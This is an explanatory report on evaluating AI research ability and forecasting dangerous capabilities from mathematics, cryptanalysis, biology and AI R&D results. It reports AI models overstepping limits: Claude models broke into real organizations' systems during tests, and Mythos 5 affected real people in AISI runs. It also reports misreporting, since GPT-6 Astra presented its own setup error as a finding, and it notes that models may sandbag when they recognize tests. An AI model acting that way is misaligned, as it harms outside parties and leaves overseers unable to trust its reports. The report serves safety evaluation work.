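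Mathematics fits the theory awkwardly too. Uzunoglu and colleagues treat a statement as obvious, not a discovery, if the training data already determine that it is true. Under a strict reading, every theorem that follows from published axioms is obvious, however hard it is to prove. The trade-off between discoveries and false statements also matters less when Lean can reject the false ones quickly than when each check takes weeks in a laboratory.

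### Solutions as a proxy for understanding

Some mathematicians think that whether AI can solve problems is the wrong question. In September 2026, 25 Fields medallists signed a statement that Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major problems. They write that solving a famous problem used to be "a certain sign of new insights and interesting methods", which other mathematicians then spent years simplifying and teaching. But they call solutions "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and warn that producing them ever faster could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop.

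The proxy worked because people generally needed new insight to solve a famous problem. The two results on the zeta function suggest that the proxy has become unreliable. Experts could learn from the October proof how old ideas fit together. The November proof establishes a much stronger theorem, but experts have so far learned little from it except that the theorem is true.

Litt makes a similar point about careers. Universities reward mathematicians for proving theorems because this used to indicate good science, but he thinks theorems are now "mispriced". Some AI results have what he calls a "last mile" flavor, because they finish a problem after deep recent work by other people. Counting solved problems credits only the last step.

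Bessis's career shows that the proxy was already imperfect before AI. His second-best theorem, he writes, has a proof only a few pages long. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding the concepts to express it. He never submitted the preprint to a journal, but one of its definitions later became a key ingredient in the work that made his reputation, his solution of a well-known conjecture.

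Others reject parts of the medallists' argument. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that what counts as understanding has always changed, and that mathematicians routinely use theorems they don't fully understand. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding is the goal but replies that universities and journals have rewarded output for decades. Gowers (2026) writes in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* that mathematicians differ over whether solving problems is a means to understanding or the reverse, and he doesn't want to call either attitude wrong.

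Recombining known ideas is not a good reason to dismiss an AI solution, since much valued human work does the same. Radziwiłł told Quanta Magazine that most consequences of the Riemann hypothesis already follow from the weaker October result, so a proof without new concepts can matter a lot. But this doesn't answer the medallists, whose statement itself refers to "AI-conceived ideas" and who are concerned that such ideas won't become part of mathematics unless people take the time to develop and explain them.

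### Finding the question

*A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress* (Kasirzadeh, 2026) contrasts two views of progress. In one, mathematicians work through a checklist of major problems. In the other, progress is open-ended and depends partly on human purposes. A fixed set of open problems can measure only the first kind, because its questions are chosen in advance.

Choosing questions well takes understanding, Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*. Someone who lacks a crucial piece of understanding can't work out what they need to know, so they can't simply ask a machine for the right answers. Tao (2026), in *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*, quotes a British academy that expects human expertise to remain essential for identifying promising questions. That is a forecast, and nobody has shown that AI systems can't learn to identify them. Litt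 describes a possible future in which models build theories and pose conjectures themselves from about 2029, though he says it isn't a prediction.

Testing this ability would take patience. A panel grading Riemann's paper in 1859 might well have passed over its most famous sentence, which states the Riemann Hypothesis. In the paper, which Aaronson (2026) quotes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Riemann wrote that he had put aside the search for a proof after some "fleeting vain attempts", because he didn't need it for his immediate purpose. Hilbert put the hypothesis on his list of problems 41 years later.

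## How is research ability tested outside mathematics?

An AI system that finds a valid proof has finished its work, and a computer can confirm this. Most other research has no such end point. As King notes, scientists establish claims by physical experiment, and experiments take time. A system can discard hundreds of proof ideas in an hour, but training even a small language model can take hours on a chip, and growing cells takes days, so part of a researcher's skill is needing few experiments.

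Results are also noisy, so a researcher who tests many changes that make no real difference is likely to see one that looks like an improvement, as with the Rubisco candidates. Repeating the test would probably expose the mistake, but would require another experiment.

The best attainable result on a research task is usually unknown, so testers can't report a score as a percentage of the maximum. A language model, for example, can't predict text perfectly, because text is partly unpredictable, but nobody knows how small its errors could become.

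### Using people as the scale

Testers can instead give the same task to human experts, with the same budget. They then put each result on a scale where a deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the experts' solution scores 1:

(y − n) / (e − n)

Here y is the model's result, n is the weak solution's and e is the experts'. For example, if the prediction error is 5.0 for the weak solution, 4.0 for the experts' solution and 3.8 for the model's, the model scores 1.2.

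With this scale, nobody has to estimate in advance how hard the task is or how good a solution could be. The experts' attempts show how far skilled people get within the time budget, though better experts or a longer budget would change what a score of 1 means. The scale is undefined if the experts make no progress, because e then equals n and the formula divides by zero. It suits tasks where people can make partial progress, which rules out many open problems in mathematics.

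### Designing experiments in machine learning

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, used human attempts to measure part of what they call research taste, the ability to choose problems, design experiments and interpret the results. They supplied the problems and tested the other two abilities on eight open-ended tasks in AI research. A run goes like this:

1. The model under test, called the Researcher, reads the task and describes an experiment in words.
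2. A second AI system, the Coder, writes the code and runs it on a single H100, a chip used for training AI. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, and nobody tells it whether the Researcher is a person or a model.
3. The Researcher reads the Coder's report, which includes a score on practice data, and designs the next experiment.
4. The run ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours in all. The final score comes from test data that the Researcher never sees.

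The fixed Coder separates skill at choosing experiments from skill at programming. Working through it didn't seem to hold the models back, since Claude Opus 4.8 was about as efficient when it did both jobs itself.

Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret to prevent contamination, but they published a similar one that they didn't use. In it, the Researcher chooses 500 million tokens from about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages, and the Coder trains a small language model on them. The score is the model's prediction error, with every language counting equally. The Researcher has to decide how much junk to remove and also how many times to repeat the Zulu text, because the collection has only 12 million tokens of Zulu, compared with 1.47 billion of Chinese.

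The 24 human experts had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field before starting. They used the same Coder and budgets, and could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts tried each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

### How the efficiency figure works

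The main measure, the compute multiplier, compares how much chip time a model and the best expert need to reach the same score. Jaffe and Sherburn take the lower of the two final scores and find when the better run first reached it. If the expert finishes with a certain score after 40 hours and the model reaches it after 20, the multiplier is 2. If the model finishes with a certain score after 40 hours and the expert reached it after 10, the multiplier is 0.25. They average these ratios over six runs per task, then over the tasks.

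| Model | Compute multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 0.03 | not stated |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03–0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, on seven tasks | 1.68 | 0.76–3.81 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 |

A multiplier of 2.3 means achieving in about 17 hours what took the best expert 40 hours. The interval is wide because there are few tasks and their multipliers often differ enormously. Claude Opus 5.5 refused one task, but excluding that task for everyone barely changed the model's result.

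The figure of 2.3 is partly indirect. A comparison with experts works best for models near human level, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare each model with GPT-4, the experts or Claude Opus 5.0, whichever is closest in date. They compare Opus 5.5 with Opus 5.0, then use the measured gap between Opus 5.0 and the experts to convert the result into human terms.

The multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025, and has since doubled about every 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). But the models' final scores, on the scale where the experts score 1, have doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period.

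The two trends are compatible because progress within a run slows down. Suppose an expert's score rises by 0.1 with each doubling of chip time and reaches 1 after 40 hours. A model that is always 0.1 ahead reaches 1 after 20 hours, so its multiplier is 2, although its score after 40 hours is only 10% better than the expert's. The three-month doubling time measures time saved, so the slower trend is the one that shows how much better the results are getting.

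### What the experts still did better

The strongest experts began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. It also tended to combine several training runs in one experiment, while people usually changed one thing at a time.

Models are getting better at predicting what an experiment will show, which would let them skip some experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to use earlier runs to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. They estimated the unavoidable error by repeating 24 experiments nine times each. Models have closed about half the gap between that minimum and the error from guessing that the score won't change.

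All eight tasks give quick, reliable feedback, which much research does not. For four of them, Jaffe and Sherburn made versions that hid the scoring method and the practice scores. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Claude Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, neither fall is statistically significant. The experts could see the scores while they worked, and they might also have been slower without them.

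The tasks also required little originality. Claude Fable 5.0 classified 540 of the models' chosen solutions and found none with a component that was new to the literature. The experts, who set the baseline, used no new components either. Of their solutions, 20% followed an existing recipe, 72% combined published components and 8% modified one. The test therefore can't show how models would compare with experts on a problem that needs a new idea.

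The comparison favors the human experts in some ways. Their score is the best of several attempts, while a model's is an average. A run by Claude Opus 5.5 also cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The model might have done considerably better with equal spending.

### Choosing what to study

Other tests cover the choice of research ideas, which Jaffe and Sherburn left out. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 proposals by AI agents with what researchers in four areas, including code generation and machine learning systems, went on to study. The agents fell well short of the human communities. They were better at finding the general directions people pursued than at turning those directions into the concrete approaches people chose. Making the groups of proposals up to 17 times larger didn't close the gap.

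Like other tests based on similarity, this one gives no credit for a good idea that people didn't pursue. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark uses expert opinion instead. It contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and a model is scored on how often it agrees with experienced researchers about which proposal in each pair is better. Anthropic estimates that researchers agree with the benchmark's labels 77% of the time, so a typical researcher would dispute about 21 of the 92. A model that disagreed as often might have judgment as good as theirs.

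### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI has tested models on work that its staff regularly do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. Graders check each output against a list of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met that standard on any task in November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. However, two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

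A model can easily average 82% without fully completing any task. If a task had ten requirements and a model had an independent 82% chance of meeting each, it would meet all ten only 14% of the time. In practice, models probably keep missing the hard requirements, which would make complete success even rarer.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in which GPT-6 Astra ran a trial experiment and gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. GPT-6 Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. In a design task, Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered graph despite having many examples of Epoch's style, while a staff designer made a clean, simple one.

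Epoch has also removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on its first try. Epoch now partly automates that work. The statement "No model met the standard on any task" therefore applies only to the remaining tasks, and it will stay true for longer if Epoch removes each task that models master.

### Why both results can be true

A model can be more efficient than the best expert in one test and fall short of an ordinary employee in the other because mistakes have different consequences. In TasteVal, only the solution that the Researcher finally chooses counts, so a badly designed experiment just wastes some chip time, and a poor practice score reveals the problem. In Epoch's test, GPT-6 Astra got no warning that its token limit was too low, and one such error is enough to make a report unusable.

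The human standards also differ. The experts in TasteVal worked on unfamiliar tasks through an AI intermediary, while Epoch's employees set the standard in their usual jobs, where they know what their colleagues want.

The two tests agree more in their detailed findings than in their headline results. In TasteVal, models did worse than people at deciding which results were meaningful, and they showed the same weakness in Epoch's test. Both tests suggest that models are strong at improving a measurable result and weaker at working out what to measure or what a result means.

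### An attack on a signature scheme

In cryptography, evaluators can compare an AI system's attacks with those people have published. Cryptographers describe a scheme's strength by how much computation the best known attack needs. Finding a faster attack is an open problem because nobody knows whether one exists, but evaluators can measure how much any new attack reduces the computation needed.

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving that a message is authentic. It was designed to resist future quantum computers, was a candidate for a US standard, and had passed two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

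For the smallest version of HAWK, the estimated computation needed to recover a secret key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, and nobody had yet deployed HAWK. Its designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

The one Anthropic researcher who worked with the model had a background in theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on managing the project. The expertise that reviewers had lacked therefore probably didn't come from the researcher. Two years of review is a weaker measure of difficulty than it sounds, though, because it doesn't show how many hours experts spent looking for such an attack.

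Anthropic announced a second result at the same time, a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, calls the two results "very different in quality". The HAWK attack is also easier to check, because people can run it from start to finish and see whether it recovers a key. The AES attack requires too much computation to run. Claude found it in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

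Claude at first wouldn't attempt the AES problem because it thought an improvement was impossible. It made progress only after a researcher told it to look for new ideas, and it needed more encouragement over the following days. Claude would probably have failed a test that gave it only one plain prompt.

Neither result gives a success rate, because Anthropic chose the schemes itself and doesn't say how many attempts found nothing. It mentions several other attacks, some only slight improvements. Anthropic and academics from three universities have also built CryptanalysisBench, a fixed collection of ciphers on which others can test models.

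### An enzyme with an unknown function

In September 2026, Anthropic announced a discovery in biology in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026). About 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching a sequence database for unusual reverse transcriptases, Torres reports. These enzymes copy RNA into DNA, and biologists use them in many laboratory techniques. The agents identified 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed them to 20 for further study, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026).

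*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, reports a previously unknown family of reverse transcriptases from very large viruses that infect bacteria. The gene for the enzyme sits beside a partner gene and a row of repeated DNA units, each about 200 letters long. The repeats resemble those of CRISPR, a bacterial defense system that scientists adapted to edit genes.

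Ordinary search programs sort sequences by features that people specify beforehand, so they can miss an oddity that nobody anticipated. According to records of the agents' work, Claude read the DNA directly and recognized that the repeats were unusual. Noticing such an oddity comes closer to finding a question than solving a stated problem does, although people had told the agents which kind of enzyme to examine.

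Anthropic's scientists gave what the company calls "only high-level direction" for the search, but they did all the biochemical work afterwards. Nobody has determined what the system does. Yoon and colleagues hypothesize that the enzyme works with a set of different RNAs, because the repeats are highly active during infection. The system could be as useful as CRISPR or have little practical value, and nobody can tell which from the search.

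Machines can do the laboratory stage in some areas. King describes Adam, a robot that proposed hypotheses about yeast genes, chose and ran experiments to distinguish between them, and revised the hypotheses based on the results. Adam made new discoveries this way in the 2000s, though in a much narrower field than the one Claude searched.

The enzyme discovery has no baseline against which to measure the agents' ability. No human team searched the same database with a similar budget, and nobody knows how many equally interesting systems the agents missed. Testers could estimate how many the agents miss by running the search on data containing systems that biologists had identified but not published, then counting how many the agents found.

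Protein design offers a more direct comparison. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that Claude matched or outperformed leading human experts at designing proteins that attach to chosen targets. The company adds that checking results is more complex and expensive in the life sciences than in mathematics, which helps explain why such comparisons are rare.

### Does success in mathematics carry over?

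The results of two models on several of the same tests give a first indication. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

| Test | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Bloom's 68 open conjectures, solved in the main run | 0 | 2 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, overall | 164 | 166 |
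| Index for software engineering | 167 | 164 |
| Epoch AI's own work, October | 65% | 65% |

GPT-6 Astra also set a record of 170 on the index for mathematics, but it didn't lead in software engineering, and the two models tied on Epoch's work tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 solved none of Bloom's conjectures but had a multiplier above 1 in TasteVal. A model can therefore score zero on hard open problems and still design machine-learning experiments about as efficiently as the best expert.

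These gaps are small compared with the pace of progress. Jaffe and Sherburn's multiplier doubles every three months and also every 4.6 points on the overall index, so the leading models have been gaining about 4.6 points every three months. If the software index rises at a similar pace, a 3-point lead equals about two months of progress.

Newer versions are uneven in the same way. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on a set of 206 tasks in 11 fields, including biology, cybersecurity and materials science, but *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) found it bad at software engineering. It roughly ties with Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch's overall index but trails it by 17 points on Epoch's own work.

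Mathematical ability and other research abilities do rise together over longer periods. The models that solved open mathematical problems in 2026 are much better at experiments than the models of 2023. But almost everything about AI systems improved over those years, so this doesn't show that progress in mathematics caused the other improvements or will continue to predict them. Among models released at about the same time, mathematical ability is a poor predictor of which will do better outside mathematics.

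The HAWK attack is the clearest case of mathematical ability producing a result in another field. However, cryptanalysis is largely mathematical, and the model could test its attack on a computer. The attack is weaker evidence of research ability in biology, where a system can propose thousands of candidates in a day but must then wait weeks to learn whether any of them works.

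## What can these tests tell forecasters about dangerous research capability?

The AI model that broke HAWK solved an open problem and produced a new attack at the same time. Most solutions to open problems are much further from any danger. A forecaster who wants to get from "a model proved a conjecture" to "someone could soon use a model to create a new weapon" has to accept five claims:

1. The result is sound, meaning that the proof is correct or the measured improvement is real.
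2. The result reflects the model's ability, and the answer didn't leak to the model.
3. The ability carries over to the dangerous field.
4. The steps that come after the idea, such as experiments, obtaining materials and skilled work by hand, aren't what holds people back.
5. Someone who would cause the harm has the model and can pay to run it.

A forecaster can estimate the probability of each of the five claims, assuming the earlier ones hold, and multiply the estimates to get the probability that all five hold. With estimates of 95%, 90%, 60%, 30% and 50%, for example, the result is 7.7%. Becoming certain of the first claim, that the result is sound, would raise this only to 8.1%, but becoming certain of the fourth, that laboratory work is no obstacle, would raise it to 26%. A forecaster with these estimates would therefore gain much more from a study of laboratory work than from a better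 way to check proofs.

The product covers only one route to harm, which is through new discoveries. A model that can't discover anything new could still help someone make a known weapon, so the total risk is higher than the product.

### AI research

Most experiments in AI research run on computers, and the company that develops a model already has the model and the chips. If the model can do AI research, the company faces few obstacles to using it for that. The main worry is that a company will hand so much of its research to AI that progress becomes too fast for people to check.

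Forecasters can look at the pace of AI progress itself instead of inferring this danger from mathematics. The most detailed measurement is in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the main finding, which is that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did in the year and a half before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to the research probably explains most of the increase.

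Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, has estimated how much AI must be helping researchers to produce such an effect. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons as follows:

1. Models improve through better methods and through more computing power for training. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve roughly 2 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace.
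2. Finding better methods takes researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labor, so a speedup of 2 to 3 times needs 4 to 9 times as much labor.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the extra labor has to keep growing. Cotra's rough guess for today is 10 times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12. The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that extra labor can partly make up for a shortage of experiments. A discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa, also of METR, considers the opposite assumption, that work other than coding strictly limits what researchers can finish. If that work takes half their time, even instant coding can't more than double their output. METR saw no such bottleneck at Anthropic, according to Mowshowitz, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks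 from the public version.

### Biological and chemical weapons

Success on open mathematical problems is much weaker evidence of the ability to do weapons research. *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* describes a world where AI can prove within hours anything that a mathematician could prove in ten years, while people still do most other work. Such a system would transform mathematics and the most mathematical parts of computer science and physics, but not necessarily biology. Ability is uneven even within mathematics. In an interview with Epoch AI, Litt called research mathematics a "high-dimensional skill".

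A person with a good design must also make it work in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much AI helps with that. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to carry out five procedures that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models of the time, with safety filters switched off. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions.

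Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial can't rule out a large effect in either direction. The 95% interval for the success rate with AI runs from about a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate. Other results suggested a modest benefit. More people in the AI group succeeded at growing cells (69% against 55%), and that group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. When the researchers later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

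Unlike a test on open problems, this trial uses five tasks that biologists know how to do, so a failure can't mean that the task is impossible. The group without AI shows what people manage on their own. But the results apply to novices using models from 2025. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a later reply in which Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, mentions "concerning results" in the company's own trials of AI help with biology. He added that Anthropic had blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons.

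The trial also provides little evidence about governments, which can hire people with the laboratory skills that novices lack. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programs, and adds that access to leading models could speed these up. It blocked almost all biology questions when it launched Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same model, but Mythos has looser restrictions and is available only to organizations that pass a check. Such controls can fail unnoticed. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic had disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its filters.

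### Computer security

In computer security, solving a problem comes closer to producing a usable weapon than it does in other fields. A model can often check an attack within seconds by running it, whereas 50 attempts in a laboratory could take years. Because it can try many times, the model doesn't need a high success rate. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of working and failures have no consequences, 50 attempts give it a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

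Accidents during tests have shown that models' hacking skills work outside simulations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organizations' systems. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records of its models' work and found no other cases as serious.

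The UK's AI Security Institute had a similar problem with a test in which it deliberately allowed internet access. Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organizations. The models in all these incidents ran without the public versions' safeguards, which an outsider would first have to get around.

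| Claim | AI research | New biological or chemical weapons | Computer security |
|---|---|---|---|
| The result is sound | Usually checkable, but scores are noisy | Hard to check without building something harmful | Easy to check by running the attack |
| The answer didn't leak | Matters little, because any method that works speeds up research | Matters a lot | Matters little, because old attacks still work on many systems |
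| The ability carries over | Well where a score guides the work, less well where judgment does | Unclear | Well for attacks on encryption |
| Later steps are no obstacle | Experiments may need too much computing power | An obstacle for novices, less so for states | Few obstacles |
| The people involved have the model and the money | Yes, the developer does | Depends on controls over access | Depends on controls and cost |

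Leakage is a smaller problem for tests of dangerous capability than for tests of scientific discovery. When GPT-5 found forgotten papers on Erdős problems, this was not evidence that it could prove new theorems. But a model that found scattered papers about a known weapon could do harm without discovering anything new.

### Why successes and failures count differently

Epoch AI describes AI's results in research mathematics as an "existence proof". One sound success shows that a particular system can do a task, and often how much it costs. The attack on HAWK cost about $100,000, which many criminal groups could afford. According to Aaronson's *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem took at least $15 million of computing. Few groups could spend that much on one problem, but the price will fall if computing gets cheaper or models become more efficient.

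A failure has many more possible explanations than a success. The budget may have been too small, or the problem may have no solution. The testers may also have been poor at elicitation, which means finding the prompts, tools and procedures that get the best performance out of a model. By the time anyone reads the result, a better model may also exist.

Passing a hard test can change a forecast much more than failing it. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has some ability. A model with the ability would pass the test 20% of the time, and a model without it would appear to pass 1% of the time, through leakage or a grading error. A pass raises the forecaster's estimate from 30% to 90%, while a failure lowers it only to 26%. If a model with the ability passed 90% of the time instead, a failure would lower the estimate to 4%.

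To rule out a danger, testers therefore need tasks that a dangerous model would almost certainly pass, and they are running out of tasks that models still fail. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to use 38 of its hardest software tasks to set an upper limit on Claude Mythos 5's abilities, but the tasks weren't enough. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. In an open-ended research task, for example, the model had made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on.

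By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research no longer distinguished between strong models either, according to the blog post that noted the gap in the filters. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also "getting harder to measure".

Open problems are good for detecting new abilities, and models won't run out of them soon. But they are poor for showing that a model is safe, because a model that can't solve the Collatz conjecture can still be dangerous.

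### How much warning the Erdős list gave

Results on a hard test can change quickly, as Bloom's 68 conjectures show. GPT-6 Astra had solved five of them by early September 2026, counting its extra attempts. Adamczewski and Bloom note that the total was 17 by 29 October, many of them through OpenAI's October release.

If a government had decided in August to treat five solutions as a warning, it would have had that warning on 1 September, 35 days before OpenAI's release. If it had counted only official scores, it would have seen two solutions and might have had no warning.

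The warning was shorter than 35 days, because the October model must have existed before OpenAI published its results. If it already had its abilities three weeks before publication, the warning was two weeks. Anthropic gave METR (2026) about the same amount of time, ten business days, to test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. Two weeks is far too short for a trial like the one with novices, which took eight weeks in the laboratory and another six months to reach publication.

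A steady rise in ability looks like a jump when most of the problems on a list are about equally hard, so the jump doesn't imply that the models improved suddenly. The Rasch model, for example, predicts success from ability minus difficulty. If the difficulty of all 68 conjectures were 3.3 units above an AI model's ability, the AI model would solve about two of them. A successor two units more able would solve about 15.

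Testers can get earlier warning by including problems at many levels of difficulty. Several leading models that still scored zero on Bloom's list solved between a quarter and almost half of the conjectures they tried from the encyclopedia of integer sequences. A forecaster following both lists would have seen steady progress on the easier one. But neither list covers a dangerous field, so even an early warning would leave open whether the ability carries over to one.

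### Models that outsiders can't test

OpenAI hadn't released the model behind its October results, so nobody outside the company could have tested it beforehand. Forecasters who rely on public models learn about new capabilities late, and they may also misjudge the trend.

Anthropic's models are an example. According to Mowshowitz, someone who plotted only the public ones could argue that progress jumped once, when the Mythos models appeared, and otherwise kept the same pace. That argument fails once the internal models are included, because they show continued faster progress. Adding the most recent ones raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times.

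Companies can also run their models on a larger scale than most customers can. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, loosely put the difference in computing power at 10,000 times. That isn't a measurement, but even a much smaller difference would matter on open problems, where a model that fails at first sometimes succeeds with more attempts and a bigger budget.

An outside review can narrow this gap if the company cooperates. Anthropic gave METR internal data on training, computing and test scores, and let it interview staff. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Readers can see METR's overall conclusions but can't check much of the reasoning. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

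### Harmless substitutes for dangerous questions

Testers can't responsibly find out whether research ability carries over to weapons by asking a model to invent one, because a correct answer would itself be harmful. The answer could leak, and someone would have to build the weapon to check that it worked. Even a list of the most promising questions could help an attacker. An open conjecture about whole numbers has none of these drawbacks, which is probably one reason so much of the evidence about AI's research ability comes from mathematics.

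Testers choose a harmless problem that calls for skills similar to those used in dangerous research. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 with two scenarios, one about phages and one about rare-earth elements. Phages infect bacteria, not people, but planning work with them requires knowledge of viruses and judgment about which experiments are worth doing. For AI research, METR used a contest in which the goal is to train a small language model as quickly as possible on a limited budget.

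The more closely a substitute task resembles the dangerous one, the better it should predict performance on that task, but the more harmful its answers become. Testers can't measure how well it predicts without running the dangerous test too, but they could get a rough idea by using pairs of harmless tasks. If a model's score on planning phage experiments predicted its score on planning experiments with a plant virus, they would have more reason to trust the phage score as a predictor of performance on other tasks.

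A substitute can also fail if the model recognizes it as a test and holds back or behaves unusually well. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. The security incidents show the opposite danger, where a mistake in the setup turns a harmless substitute into a real attack.

### How Anthropic decides

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, "with some uncertainty". In November 2026 it decided that Mythos 5.2 hadn't reached CB-2 either.

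That decision rests partly on the phage and rare-earth exercises, in which people worked with the model for up to 16 hours and experts graded their reports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results:

- Of the 32 participants, 27 said that they couldn't have finished in the time without the model.
- Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5.
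- No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- The model overrated the novelty of small changes to existing work and cited papers that were only loosely relevant.

The time saved is impressive, but it would be of little use to someone whose plan doesn't work. The low feasibility scores are therefore the stronger reason to think the model can't replace rare experts. Still, factors other than the model's ability could have lowered the scores. The teams had only 16 hours, for example, and reported problems with the software around the model.

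Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is probably below CB-2, but complains that Anthropic hasn't made clear what result would have changed its mind. Each new model scores a little higher, and each time the company decides the increase isn't enough. Mowshowitz expects that someone will eventually find a way around the models' weaknesses, and writes, "I am not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance."

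This objection is strong because the exercises measure only what people achieved with one version of the model in two days. They can't show how close the teams came to overcoming the model's weaknesses, and a better procedure for checking its judgment might remove several of those weaknesses at once. Anthropic could partly answer the objection by announcing in advance what feasibility score would trigger the threshold and by giving some teams much more time.

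The threshold for AI research is more precise. As Cotra explains it, Anthropic will consider it met when its models are improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI's contribution is a plausible cause of the speedup. Even so, people disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed it. The company said in a stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has, and Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 didn't trigger it.

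METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July were already past this early warning threshold, although the risk of catastrophe from them was low. METR published the review on 5 November, so if the models had passed the threshold, the public learned of the early warning 16 weeks late.

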